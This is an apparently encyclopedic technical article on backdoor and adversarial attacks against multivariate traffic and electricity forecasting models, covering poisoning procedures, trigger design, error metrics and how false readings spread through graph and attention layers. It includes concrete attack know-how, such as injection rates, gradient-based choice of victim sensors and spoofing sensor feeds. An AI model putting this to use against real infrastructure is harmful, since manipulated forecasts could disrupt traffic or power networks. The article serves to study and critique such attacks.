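# Backdoor attacks on multivariate and spatio-temporal forecasting models

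## How forecasting models are trained and what a backdoor is

Multivariate time series forecasting predicts several related quantities together, such as traffic at hundreds of road sensors or the electricity use of hundreds of customers, from their past values. Much current work uses neural networks trained on long records of such readings. A backdoor attack sabotages such a network before it goes into service. The attacker arranges for the model to forecast normally until a short pattern, the trigger, appears in its recent inputs. The model then produces a forecast with a shape the attacker chose in advance. *BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on multivariate forecasting, after researchers had studied backdoors in image classifiers for seven years.

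A manipulated forecast causes harm only when a person or system acts on it. Lin and colleagues cite Google's Project Green Light as a case in which traffic forecasts help set the timing of traffic lights, and they argue that manipulated inputs could cause widespread congestion. However, their experiments measure only forecast error and do not simulate any junctions. *Mind the Intention* (2026) studies backdoors in forecasts used to operate electricity distribution networks, the local part of the power grid, and criticises earlier attacks for optimising forecast error alone. The criticism seems fair, because an error of a given size may cost a grid operator far more at the evening peak than at three in the morning.

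### From one long series to training pairs

One traffic dataset covers 307 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, each of which counts the vehicles that pass in every five-minute interval. The readings form a table $X$ with $T$ rows, one per time step, and $N$ columns, one per sensor. Each column is a variable, or channel. For January and February 2018, $N = 307$ and $T = 16{,}992$, which is 59 days of 288 steps.

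A forecast starts from some moment $t$, the forecast origin. The model receives the rows just before $t$, the history window, and predicts the rows from $t$ onward, as many as its horizon allows. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, give the usual short-term setting for five-minute traffic data as 12 steps in and 12 steps out, an hour of each. Writing $x_t$ for the row at time $t$, the history and the true future are

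$$H_t=(x_{t-12},\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad F_t=(x_t,\dots,x_{t+11}).$$

The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. With 307 sensors, it maps 3,684 input values to 3,684 output values. Long-term forecasting has the same form but uses larger windows, typically 96 input steps and between 96 and 720 output steps.

All the training examples come from one table. The first pair of history and future has its origin at the earliest row with 12 rows before it, and each later pair moves the origin forward by one row. Each pair covers 24 rows and shares 23 of them with the next pair, so a stretch of $L$ rows yields $L-23$ pairs. Researchers commonly split this dataset in time order into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves 10,195 rows for training. *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (2023) lists 10,172 training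 pairs, which matches the formula. A reading well inside the table appears in 24 pairs, in 12 as part of the history and in 12 as part of the future, so anyone who alters it alters 24 training examples.

Training then looks for the parameters that make the average error over all these pairs small:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t}\ell\big(f_\theta(H_t),F_t\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs and the loss $\ell$ is usually the mean absolute or mean squared difference between forecast and truth.

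### Variables that have places

Traffic data are spatio-temporal as well as multivariate, because each series comes from a sensor at a particular place on a road network. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) represent this network as a directed graph. Each sensor is a node, and the link between two sensors has the weight $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them by road and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. The weight is zero beyond a cut-off distance. Road distance matters because two sensors on opposite carriageways may be a few metres apart and record quite different speeds. Direction also matters because, according to Li and colleagues, the traffic downstream of a sensor influences its future speed more than the traffic upstream does.

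Other multivariate series, such as the seven correlated measurements taken at an electricity transformer, have no such map. Even for traffic, many general-purpose forecasting models, including the three that Lin and colleagues attack, receive only the table $X$ and must learn any links between sensors from its values.

### The benchmark data

Forecasting research relies on a few public datasets, and the attack papers use the same ones. The traffic datasets come from PeMS, the Performance Measurement System of the California Department of Transportation. *How Different from the Past?* (2025) reports that PeMS has about 40,000 detectors and aggregates their 30-second readings into five-minute intervals. The traffic dataset sizes below come from Yin and colleagues, and the other sizes come from *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

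| Dataset | Variables | Time steps | Interval | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 26,208 | 5 min | Traffic flow, Sep–Nov 2018 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 16,992 | 5 min | Traffic flow, Jan–Feb 2018 |
| PEMS07 | 883 | 28,224 | 5 min | Traffic flow, May–Aug 2017 |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 17,856 | 5 min | Traffic flow, Jul–Aug 2016 |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 17,420 each | 1 hour | Transformer load and oil temperature, China |
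| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 69,680 each | 15 min | The same quantities, sampled more often |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | Consumption of individual customers |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 10 min | Meteorological variables, 2020 |
| Exchange | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | Currencies against the US dollar, 1990–2016 |

The appendix of *BackTime* describes the Weather dataset as hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, but this is probably a mistake. The size the appendix lists, 52,696 by 21, matches the ten-minute series in the table.

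The traffic sets are also small and simple by current standards. Each covers two or three months with a fixed list of sensors. Yin and colleagues have assembled PeMS records that span up to 27 years, in which the list of sensors changes from year to year.

### A backdoor in a classifier, then in a forecaster

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a network to recognise road signs. The training data included pictures of stop signs that bore a small mark, such as a yellow Post-it note, and were labelled as speed limit signs. The network's accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1% compared with a network trained on clean data, but it classified a stop sign with the mark as a speed limit sign.

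Buyers usually check a network by measuring its accuracy on held-out pictures, which misses the backdoor because none of those pictures has a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects only the note, with a final layer that lets the note detector override the sign classifier. The user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, and poisoned training has to find a single set of weights that does both jobs.

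A backdoor attack requires interference before training ends, to plant the behaviour, and again when the model is in use, to trigger it. In a test-time attack, someone makes small changes to the inputs of a model trained without tampering, exploiting mistakes it was already prone to.

Forecasting data has no class labels to change, so the attacker alters the series itself. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The attacker picks a time $t$ and some variables, then overwrites the last few readings before $t$ with the trigger. The attacker also replaces the readings from $t$ onward with the target pattern, which is the shape the forecasts should take. The pattern starts from the level of the last reading before the trigger, so that it fits the local traffic level. In traffic experiments, the trigger often lasts four steps and the pattern seven. With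 five-minute steps and $t$ at 8:00, the trigger runs from 7:40 to 8:00 and the false surge or dip from 8:00 to 8:35. A model trained on enough of these altered stretches learns that the pattern follows the trigger, much as it learns regular patterns such as the evening rush.

The backdoored forecaster must be as accurate as a clean model when the history contains no trigger. When the trigger is present, its forecast for the target variables must follow the target pattern, and its forecasts for the other variables must not change. The trigger appears in the poisoned variables, which may be the target variables, as in the procedure above, or different ones.

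Papers state the amount of tampering as an injection rate, commonly 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables. In the training part of PEMS04, that is about 306 timestamps and 92 sensors. The attacker rewrites eleven steps for each chosen timestamp, so the tampering can affect up to a third of the rows, rather than just 3%, and roughly a tenth of all readings. The totals are lower if some timestamps are close enough for their rewritten steps to overlap.

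In general form, with $D_c$ for the clean training pairs and $D_p$ for the poisoned ones, Xiang and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_p}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y'\big).$$

Here $x'$ is a history with the trigger in it and $y'$ is a future that contains the target pattern. The first term keeps ordinary forecasts accurate and the second ties the pattern to the trigger. A victim who trains on a poisoned file never writes this sum down. Ordinary training over all the pairs produces it anyway, with each term weighted by its share of the data. (With overlapping windows the border between $D_c$ and $D_p$ is blurry, since many windows catch only part of a trigger.)

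Who runs the training depends on the scenario. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, assume that the attacker can edit the training data but knows nothing about the model the victim will train on it. The attacker designs triggers using a surrogate model, which is their own forecaster standing in for the victim's. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim outsources all of the training to a malicious service, which can also reweight the two terms. In both scenarios, someone must later get the trigger into live readings. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could be done by tampering with a few sensors or smart meters, spoofing their messages in transit, or breaking into a data feed upstream. In their experiments, both groups edited recorded data and did not tamper with physical sensors.

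### Clean, target and side error

Classification papers can report how often the trigger produces the wrong label. A forecast is a row of numbers that lands more or less near the attacker's shape, so the forecasting papers report distances, mostly the mean absolute error (MAE). Choose a set $J$ of positions in the forecast, each a future step $s$ of a variable $n$, and a reference value $r$ for each. Then

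$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{(s,n)\in J}\big|\hat{y}_{s,n}-r_{s,n}\big|,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast. The three errors in the attack literature are this one formula with different inputs, positions and references.

| Error | Input | Positions | Reference | Symbols in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | No trigger | Whole forecast | Truth | MAE_C, M_c |
| Target error | Trigger | Where the attacker wants the pattern | Target pattern | MAE_A, MAE_P, MAE_pa, M_p^a |
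| Side error | Trigger | Where the attacker wants no change | Truth | MAE_pn, M_p^c |

A made-up example with a horizon of four steps shows how these errors can differ. Sensor A will record 100 vehicles at every step, and the attacker wants the forecast to be 100, 130, 160, 130. With the trigger present, the model predicts 104, 122, 150, 126. These predictions differ from the attacker's pattern by 4, 8, 10 and 4, so the target error is 6.5, while their average error against the true values is 25.5. Sensor B, which the attacker did not mean to affect, will record 80 at every step, and the model predicts 82, 79, 83, 80, so the side error is 1.5. A low target error means the attack is strong, and low clean and side errors mean it is hard to notice from the forecasts.

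The papers define target error and side error slightly differently. Liu and colleagues compute target error only on the steps that hold the pattern, and count the remaining steps of the same variable towards side error. Xiang and colleagues compute target error over the target variable's full horizon, and side error only over the other variables. In their default setting, the pattern fills 52 of the 96 steps and the true values fill the rest, so part of their target error measures ordinary forecasting error.

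Target error also needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned model's forecast lies at some distance from the attacker's pattern. Lin and colleagues point out that this distance can be small by chance when the pattern resembles the real future. They trained three unpoisoned models on PEMS03, and the clean errors ranged from 15.78 to 20.00 vehicles per step. Measured against a cone-shaped target pattern, the same models' errors ranged from 28.63 to 39.86. The lowest, 28.63, came from a model called TimesNet, so a poisoned TimesNet with a target error of 29 on that dataset would be no closer to the pattern than an unpoisoned one.

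## How a forecasting model differs from a classifier as a target

Lin and colleagues list several reasons why the method used against image classifiers, which marks some training pictures and gives them a false label, does not transfer directly to forecasting. A forecaster's target is a sequence of numbers instead of a label. The attacker must choose the trigger before seeing the readings it will replace. The target pattern is part of the training series and has to look plausible there. Training windows may hold only part of a trigger or pattern, people cannot check a series by looking at it, and the variables depend on one another. Some of these differences affect every attack on a forecaster, but others matter only when the attacker edits the data file, or only for certain models.

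### A target made of numbers

An attacker targeting a classifier of ten road signs has ten labels to choose from, whereas one targeting a forecaster can aim for a forecast of any shape. The classifier's label changes completely once the trigger raises the score for "speed limit" above the other scores. A forecaster's output changes gradually, so a trigger that works half as well produces roughly half the false surge. With the usual settings on PEMS04, the attacker tries to bring 644 predicted values (seven future steps at 92 sensors) close to chosen targets.

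The target also moves with the input. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$T(x)=b(x)+p,$$

where $p$ is a fixed template and $b(x)$ is the last reading before the trigger. At the same sensor, a false surge might start from 40 vehicles at night and from 400 in the morning, whereas every marked stop sign gets the same label. The model has to carry the recent level forward and add a shape to it. Forecasters learn to carry the recent level forward anyway, so the task is probably easier than the figure of 644 suggests.

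Researchers have tested a much narrower range of targets than the theory allows. Liu et al. and Nguyen et al. follow Lin et al. in testing three shapes: a cone, an upward trend and an up-and-down movement.

### A false answer that sits in the record

The false answer in a poisoned image dataset is a label stored beside the picture, while in a forecasting dataset it is a series of readings that later windows use as history and that anyone can see by plotting the column. Liu and colleagues therefore cap the size of both the trigger and the pattern in proportion to each variable's standard deviation. This cap limits the harm an attacker can do through the data file. To make a model forecast an empty motorway at 8:00, the attacker would have to insert many false readings of an empty motorway at that time.

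Repeating the pattern could also expose the attack. At the usual injection rates, the training part of PEMS04 would hold 306 × 92 = 28,152 copies of it. Each copy may look ordinary, but together they make the poisoned stretches unusually alike. On the Weather dataset, Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows lay abnormally close to their nearest neighbours in the attacked variables.

There is little direct evidence that the patterns pass as normal data. Liu and colleagues trained an anomaly detector called USAD on clean data and ran it on poisoned training sets from three traffic datasets. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, was between 0.49 and 0.53 against their own attack and between 0.53 and 0.57 against the attack of Lin and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues counted the timestamps with triggers as the anomalies, so an alarm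 set off by the false surge itself counted as a mistake. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the pattern looks plausible.

Lin and colleagues add that people cannot judge a series by eye. Anyone can see the Post-it note in the picture of the stop sign, but the two months of PEMS04 amount to 18,113 daily curves, and a football match could have caused a bump in one of them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that checking a series takes expertise in its field, which makes a trusted clean dataset expensive for defenders to build.

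This is true of inspection by eye, but traffic data allow checks that photographs do not. An operator can compare a reading with the same hour last week or with the next sensor down the road. If the model predicts a surge from 8:00 to 8:35, the operator also knows by 8:35 whether it happened, whereas a deployed image classifier's errors are rarely corrected this way. Checking the forecast against the outcome comes too late to prevent the first bad decision, and a model without a backdoor also forecasts badly when a crash closes a lane. Even so, repeated attacks on the same sensors would leave a record of errors.

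### A trigger chosen before the readings arrive

An attacker targeting an image classifier can place a trigger anywhere in the image. The same is true for time-series classifiers, which label a complete recording. TimeTrojan, an attack on such classifiers, finds the time steps to which the model is most sensitive and places the trigger there.

An attacker has less information when the forecast is live. If the forecast starts at 8:00 and the trigger fills the four readings before it, someone tampering with the sensors must choose the first false reading at about 7:40, without knowing how traffic will change over the next twenty minutes. Lin and colleagues' trigger generator therefore uses only data from before the trigger begins and expresses the trigger as offsets from the last clean reading.

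How much this constrains the attacker depends on where they intervene. Someone who controls the data feed can wait until all twelve readings have arrived, inspect them and then rewrite the last four. Nguyen and colleagues allow this, since their attacker can use anything known up to the forecast origin. A fixed trigger avoids the problem entirely. Xiang and colleagues, for example, finalize their trigger during training and reuse it for every input.

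One of the two trigger generators proposed by Liu and colleagues seems to break the rule. It is a forecaster run backwards, which takes the altered future as input and produces the trigger. With a seven-step pattern in a twelve-step horizon, the other five steps of that future are true readings from after the forecast origin. A live attacker would have to guess them, which could weaken the attack.

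### One edit in 34 training examples

A poisoned image is one training example, but an edit to a time series appears in many because training windows overlap. With windows of 12 steps in and 12 steps out, a trigger at steps $t-4$ to $t-1$ and a target pattern at steps $t$ to $t+6$ cover eleven rows. Some or all of these rows appear in 34 training pairs, which contain very different parts of the edit.

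| Forecast origin | Pairs | Trigger steps in the history | Pattern steps still to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t-15$ to $t-12$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $t-11$ to $t-4$ | 8 | 0 | 1, rising to 7 |
| $t-3$ to $t-1$ | 3 | 1, rising to 3 | 7 |
| $t$ to $t+6$ | 7 | 4 | 7, falling to 1 |
| $t+7$ and $t+8$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $t+9$ to $t+18$ | 10 | 3, falling to 0 | 0 |

Nine origins, $t$ to $t+8$, have the whole trigger in their history, and over these nine the number of pattern steps left to predict falls from seven to zero. Eleven earlier origins, $t-11$ to $t-1$, have at least part of the pattern in their future but not the whole trigger in their history, and five of these have the entire pattern in their future. Each of the seven pattern steps appears in 12 futures, which makes 84 appearances. In 56 of them, or two thirds, the history lacks the complete trigger that is supposed to explain the pattern.

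At origins $t-11$ to $t-4$, a false surge follows an ordinary history. Many clean pairs have similar histories with ordinary futures, so the surge mainly pulls normal forecasts slightly towards the pattern. The size of the pull depends on the loss. Squared error moves a forecast towards the mean of the futures that follow similar histories, so if 5% of those futures contained an extra 60 vehicles, the forecast would rise by 3. Absolute error moves it towards the median, which a small minority of odd futures hardly changes.

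The three pairs at $t-3$ to $t-1$ teach the model to react to a fragment of the trigger. This helps an attacker whose trigger arrives incomplete, but it also raises the risk that the backdoor fires by accident if the trigger begins like ordinary traffic.

The pairs from $t$ to $t+6$ link the complete trigger to the pattern, but only the pair at $t$ matches a live attack. From $t+1$ onwards, the training history contains the trigger followed by the start of the surge, but in live use the surge never happens. When the model updates its forecast at 8:05, its history contains the trigger followed by a true reading, a combination the attacker never wrote into the training file. The false forecast may therefore fade after one update, unless the attacker keeps falsifying readings.

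Finally, in the pairs at $t+7$ and $t+8$, the input contains the trigger and the whole surge, and the target is normal traffic, so the model learns that the surge ends.

### Soft identification

An attacker who tunes a trigger on a surrogate model has to decide how much each of these pairs should count. In classification the answer is yes or no, because a picture either carries the mark or does not. Lin and colleagues use a graded weight, which they call soft identification. For a forecast origin $s$, let $c(s)$ be the number of trigger steps in the history and $q(s)$ the number of pattern steps in the future. Let $L_g$ and $L_p$ be the full lengths of trigger and pattern. The weight is

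$$\beta(s)=\mathbf{1}\big[c(s)=L_g\big]\cdot\eta\!\left(\frac{q(s)}{L_p}\right).$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the whole trigger is in the history and zero otherwise. The function $\eta$ converts the share of the pattern that lies ahead into a weight, and the version in use is $\eta(x)=x$. In the example, the pair at $t$ gets weight 1, the pair at $t+1$ gets 6/7, and so on down to 1/7 at $t+6$. All other pairs get zero. The weights add to four, so the 34 pairs together count as much as four complete examples.

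The function $\eta$ must be increasing, although Lin and colleagues describe it as decreasing. The end values they state increase, and so does $\eta(x)=x$. A decreasing function would also give the greatest weight to the pairs at $t+7$ and $t+8$, which have no pattern left to predict. Liu and colleagues, who build on the same formula, state that the weight grows in proportion to the visible share of the pattern.

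The attacker uses these weights only to design the trigger. The victim's training run counts all 34 pairs equally, including the eleven that show the pattern without the whole trigger. Soft identification can fit the trigger to the useful pairs, but it cannot remove the confusing ones from the training data.

### Editing the series or editing single windows

The window problem arises because the attacker edits the series before the victim cuts it into windows, so each edit appears in every window that overlaps it. On PEMS04, 306 edits affect 34 training pairs each, for a total of 10,404 counting repeats, slightly more than the 10,172 pairs in the training set. If the attacker spread the edits evenly, practically every training pair would contain an altered reading in at least one variable, even though the injection rate is only 3% of timestamps. It would then make little sense to sort the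 pairs into clean and poisoned ones, as several defences for classifiers do.

Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem by poisoning windows one at a time. Their attacker runs the training and by default picks 10% of the windows, leaving the rest unchanged. In each chosen window, the attacker writes the trigger into the history and replaces the first part of the target variables' future with the pattern. With their default of 96 input steps and 96 output steps, a reading far from either end of the table appears in 192 windows, and it can be altered in one window but not in the next. A single data file can't contain both versions, so an attacker who can only supply data can't use this method.

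Window-level poisoning gives the attacker cleaner teaching material. Every poisoned example contains the complete trigger and the complete pattern, and the pattern never turns up after an untouched history. The altered futures also exist only inside the training run, so they need not look plausible to someone who inspects the file. (The forecast itself must still convince whoever acts on it.)

Nguyen and colleagues consider this threat less practical because the attacker must control the whole training pipeline. Xiang and colleagues reply in effect that outsourced training is a standard assumption in backdoor research. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the victim. A road authority that trains its own model on downloaded data is exposed to edits to the series, while a small utility that pays another company to train its model is exposed to both methods.

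"Injection rate" also means different things for timestamp editing and window-level poisoning. Editing 3% of timestamps in PEMS04 puts a complete trigger into as many as 27% of the training histories, but only 3% of the pairs have the trigger directly before the forecast and the whole pattern after it. Under window-level poisoning, a rate of 10% means that 10% of the pairs are complete poisoned examples. The lower rate therefore does not make the 3% attack the lighter intervention.

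### Distance instead of a success rate

*Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), which introduced TimeTrojan, tested six classifiers on six datasets and reported a 100% success rate in most cases. That rate is easy to interpret because it means every triggered series received the attacker's label.

A forecast seldom matches the attacker's pattern exactly, so a success rate would need a tolerance. In the earlier example, the forecast missed the pattern by 4, 8, 10 and 4 vehicles. That is a success if the tolerance is 10 vehicles per step and a failure if it is 5, and the forecasting task gives no reason to prefer either figure. The average distance avoids this choice but doesn't show how the misses vary between forecasts. An average of 10 could mean that every forecast misses by about 10, or that nine in ten match exactly and the tenth misses by 100.

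The warning from Lin and colleagues, that an unpoisoned model can land near the pattern by chance, can be made exact. Let $e$ be a model's mean absolute error against the truth over the steps where the pattern should appear, and let $d$ be the mean absolute distance between the pattern and the truth over the same steps. By the triangle inequality,

$$|e-d|\;\le\;\text{target error}\;\le\;e+d.$$

Suppose an unpoisoned model has $e=18$ and the attacker's pattern lies only 4 vehicles from the truth. The model's target error must fall between 14 and 22. If an attack paper reported a target error of 20 next to a clean error of 18, the attack would look successful even if the trigger had done nothing. If the pattern lay 60 vehicles from the truth, the unpoisoned model's target error would be at least 42, so a result of 20 would show that the trigger had moved the forecast toward the pattern.

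An attacker can more easily hide a pattern in the training file if it is close to normal traffic, but that closeness also makes it harder to show that the trigger had any effect.

Target error is also hard for defenders to interpret, because a rise may mean that a defence has removed the backdoor or only that it has made all the model's forecasts worse. Nguyen and colleagues call the second outcome a "false win". They adapted ABL, a defence designed for classification, and tested it on PEMS03 against a fixed random trigger. Target error rose from 17.8 to 19.1, but clean error rose from 17.6 to 19.6, so the apparent gain probably reflects a poorer forecaster.

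A small distance also does not guarantee much damage. *Mind the Intention* compared two attacks, and the one with the smaller deviation caused the larger loss in operating a power network.

### Inputs that are also outputs

The last difference Lin and colleagues list is that the variables depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels do too, but forecasting is distinctive in that each variable is both an input and an output. A false reading at one sensor can change the forecast for that sensor, its neighbours, or both.

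An attacker can exploit the links between variables without touching the training data. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* describes a test-time attack that worsens the forecast for one series by slightly altering the past values of a few others. A backdoor attacker can use the same links to place the trigger outside the target variable, since an operator who sees a strange forecast would check the target variable first. The links also carry the trigger's effects to variables the attacker meant to leave alone, which raises the side error.

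A trigger at one sensor can affect the forecast for another only if the model combines information across variables. Some forecasters process each variable separately, which rules this out.

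## How a disturbance at one sensor reaches the forecast for another

PatchTST, a widely used forecaster, handles each variable on its own. It cuts the history of one series into short patches, predicts that series from them, and then does the same for the next series. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, define such channel-independent models by the condition

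$$\hat{Y}(X)_c=\hat{Y}(X_c),$$

where $X$ is the history of all variables and $X_c$ the history of variable $c$. Someone who falsifies the readings at sensor A therefore cannot change the forecast for sensor C, whatever data the model learned from.

Poisoning one variable's training data can still affect the forecast for another, because the model applies the same function $\hat{Y}$, with the same weights, to every variable. If an attacker plants a trigger and pattern in sensor A's training data, the model may respond to that trigger in any series. The forecast for sensor C is then at risk only if the trigger appears in C's own readings.

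Models that ignore the links between variables lose little accuracy on common benchmarks. Abdelmalak and colleagues tuned the history length for each model and compared the models on seven standard datasets. PatchTST, which ignores these links, had the best average rank, 2.14, while a version of it that mixes variables ranked 5.43. They attribute this to weak links in the data. For pairs of variables, they tested whether the past of one improves a linear forecast of the other. The average test statistic was 2.46, compared with 335 for simulated systems whose equations link the variables. On those systems, the best models mixed variables. The seven datasets don't include the PEMS sets used in the attack papers, where neighbouring sensors may be more closely linked.

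### Along the links of a road graph

A graph convolution layer updates each sensor's value using its own value and those of its neighbours on the graph. In this example, three sensors are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each layer replaces a sensor's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. A false reading adds 10 to A's value. The table shows the resulting change at each sensor.

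| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 5 | 3.33 | 0 |
| After two layers | 4.17 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| After three layers | 3.47 | 2.87 | 2.22 |

In the first layer, B averages three values, so it receives a third of the disturbance, or 3.33. C averages only itself and B, which has not changed yet, so it receives nothing. In the second layer, C receives half of B's 3.33. With more layers, all three values approach 2.86 rather than zero.

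*Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a node can influence others at most as many links away as the network has layers. In traffic models, a disturbance can travel farther. The recurrent model of Li and colleagues processes the history one time step at a time and applies graph operations at each step, so a false reading early in the window has more chances to spread than one at the end.

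Real layers also multiply the averages by trained weights and apply a nonlinear function. In matrix form,

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(PH^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the sensors' values at layer $l$, $P$ does the averaging, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Suppose first that each layer has a single weight and no nonlinearity. The change at C after two layers is then $1.67\,w_1w_2$. With both weights equal to 3, C changes by 15, more than the original disturbance at A. If one weight is negative, a false rise at A lowers the value at C, and if one is close to zero, hardly anything arrives. The dilution in the table is therefore no protection in itself.

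The nonlinearity makes the effect depend on the size of the disturbance and on current traffic. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that B's value before this step is normally −5 and that the weights are 1. A disturbance of 10 at A raises it to −1.67. ReLU turns both values into zero, so C does not change. A disturbance of 30 raises B's value to 5, and C changes by 2.5.

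### Between any two variables

Attention across variables removes the distance limit. iTransformer, a model of this kind, converts each variable's whole history into a vector and updates variable $i$ with a weighted sum over all variables:

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

The model uses trained weights to compute the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the variables' histories, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. Sensors A and C now affect each other in a single layer even if they are at opposite ends of the city. If A has a weight of 0.2 in C's sum, a change of 10 in A's $v$ changes the sum by 2. If the weights are equal across 307 sensors, it changes the sum by 0.03. However, the false readings also change A's $k$, which changes the weight $a_{CA}$. A suitable trigger could thus raise both A's weight in the sum and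 the value it contributes.

Other models mix variables in different ways. TimesNet, one of the models that Lin and colleagues attack, first combines the readings of all variables at each time step into one vector. Graph WaveNet and MTGNN are graph models, but they learn some or all of their links from the data, so a disturbance in them need not spread along the roads.

### Test-time attacks on traffic models

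Researchers demonstrated this spread in normally trained models before anyone planted a backdoor in a multivariate forecaster. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that changes designed for a single sensor could spread through a large part of a traffic graph.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, altered the readings from a tenth of the sensors. Their main target was Graph WaveNet, which used 12 time steps of speed data to forecast the next 12. The data came from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY) and 207 in Los Angeles (METR-LA). An attacker working in real time does not know the future traffic, so the attack adds a little random noise to the model's own forecast and treats the result as the truth. Without the noise, the forecast would be compared with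 itself, and the attack would have no error to increase.

To measure how strongly each sensor's readings affect the error, the attack then computes the gradient of the error with respect to those readings, averages it over a batch of 64 examples, discards the negative parts and combines the rest into one score per sensor. The 10% of sensors with the highest scores become the victims, and this set can change over time. Finally, the attack moves the victims' readings five times in the direction that increases the error, by 0.1 each time and by at most 0.5 in total, on speeds scaled from 0 to 1.

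Liu, Liu and Jiang describe changes within this limit as imperceptible to humans, which is hard to accept. If the scale covers 0 to 80 miles per hour, an attacker could stay within the limit and still make a sensor on a free-flowing motorway report 30 instead of 70.

On PEMS-BAY, the mean absolute error roughly tripled, from 1.975 to 6.133 miles per hour. This is an increase of 211% over the original error, but the paper reports a degradation of 67.8% because it divides the increase by the error after the attack. In Los Angeles, where the model was much less accurate before the attack, the error rose by only 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94. The largest increase, reported in the appendix, was in MTGNN's error on PEMS-BAY, which went from 2.15 to 16.0.

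Careful choice of sensors contributed little to the main result. With randomly chosen victims, the error on PEMS-BAY still reached 5.90.

These averages include the attacked sensors, so they do not show how much of the damage spread. If none of it had spread, the error at the attacked tenth of the sensors would have risen by about 42 miles per hour, which is extreme but possible. An example in the paper's introduction gives more direct evidence of spread. Changes of less than 50% to a random tenth of the sensors reduced accuracy in the morning peak by 60.4% at those sensors and by up to about 47% at neighbouring ones.

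Liu, Liu and Jiang also prove an upper limit on the spread. With $\eta$ attacked sensors, each changed by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference between the model's internal values after $L$ layers with and without the attack satisfies

$$\big\|Z^{(L)}-Z'^{(L)}\big\|_2^2\le(\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\varepsilon^2\eta.$$

Here $\lambda$ bounds the weights, $\beta$ bounds the slope of the nonlinear function and $C$ is the largest number of links at any sensor. The bound is loose. For two layers of the three-sensor example, with $\lambda=\beta=1$ and $C=3$, it allows a total change of 90 (the square root of 8,100), while the actual change is 5.3. The bound explains why more layers and well-connected sensors can amplify a disturbance, but it can't predict the size of the change in a given network.

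They defended the model by training it on attacked examples. Under an attack on random sensors, the error fell from 6.15 to 2.47, and the error on clean data rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. They did not report how this defence performed against their strongest attack.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, Zhang (2026) argues that network-wide averages hide the attacks that matter. Zhang attacked five graph models and measured the error on a stretch of five connected sensors. The main attack imitates a real traffic jam by keeping the false readings smooth over time and consistent with neighbouring sensors. Against Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, it raised the error on the stretch from 1.9 to 41.1 miles per hour. If errors elsewhere stayed the same, the average over all 325 sensors would rise by only 0.6 miles per hour.

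The same arithmetic applies to side error in backdoor papers. The average error over hundreds of variables can be small even if the trigger has ruined the forecasts for a few of the target's neighbours.

Zhang's attack alters the readings of the five target sensors as well as their immediate neighbours, so it does not show how much of the error spreads from the neighbours. Extending the false readings to sensors three links away increased the error, in one case from 13.7 to 34.8, even though that model had been trained against the narrower attack. The distant readings may have caused the increase directly, but a wider false jam also lets the attacker falsify the target sensors' readings more heavily without breaking the consistency rule.

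### Damaging a forecast without touching its series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) provides the cleaner test because its attack never alters the history of the target series. The model, DeepVAR, forecasts ten series together and gives a range of likely values for each. It received 96 hours of hourly electricity data, and the attacker tried to halve or double one customer's forecast for 24 hours ahead. The attacker could change past readings for a limited number of the other nine customers. Each reading could move by up to half of the largest value in the history, which is again a generous limit.

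The paper tests two versions of the attack. The deterministic version first finds harmful changes to all the series, then keeps only the changes to the series it altered most. The probabilistic version learns a distribution of random changes that alter only a few series on average. Both measure error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares the whole predicted range with the true value. A lower loss means a better forecast.

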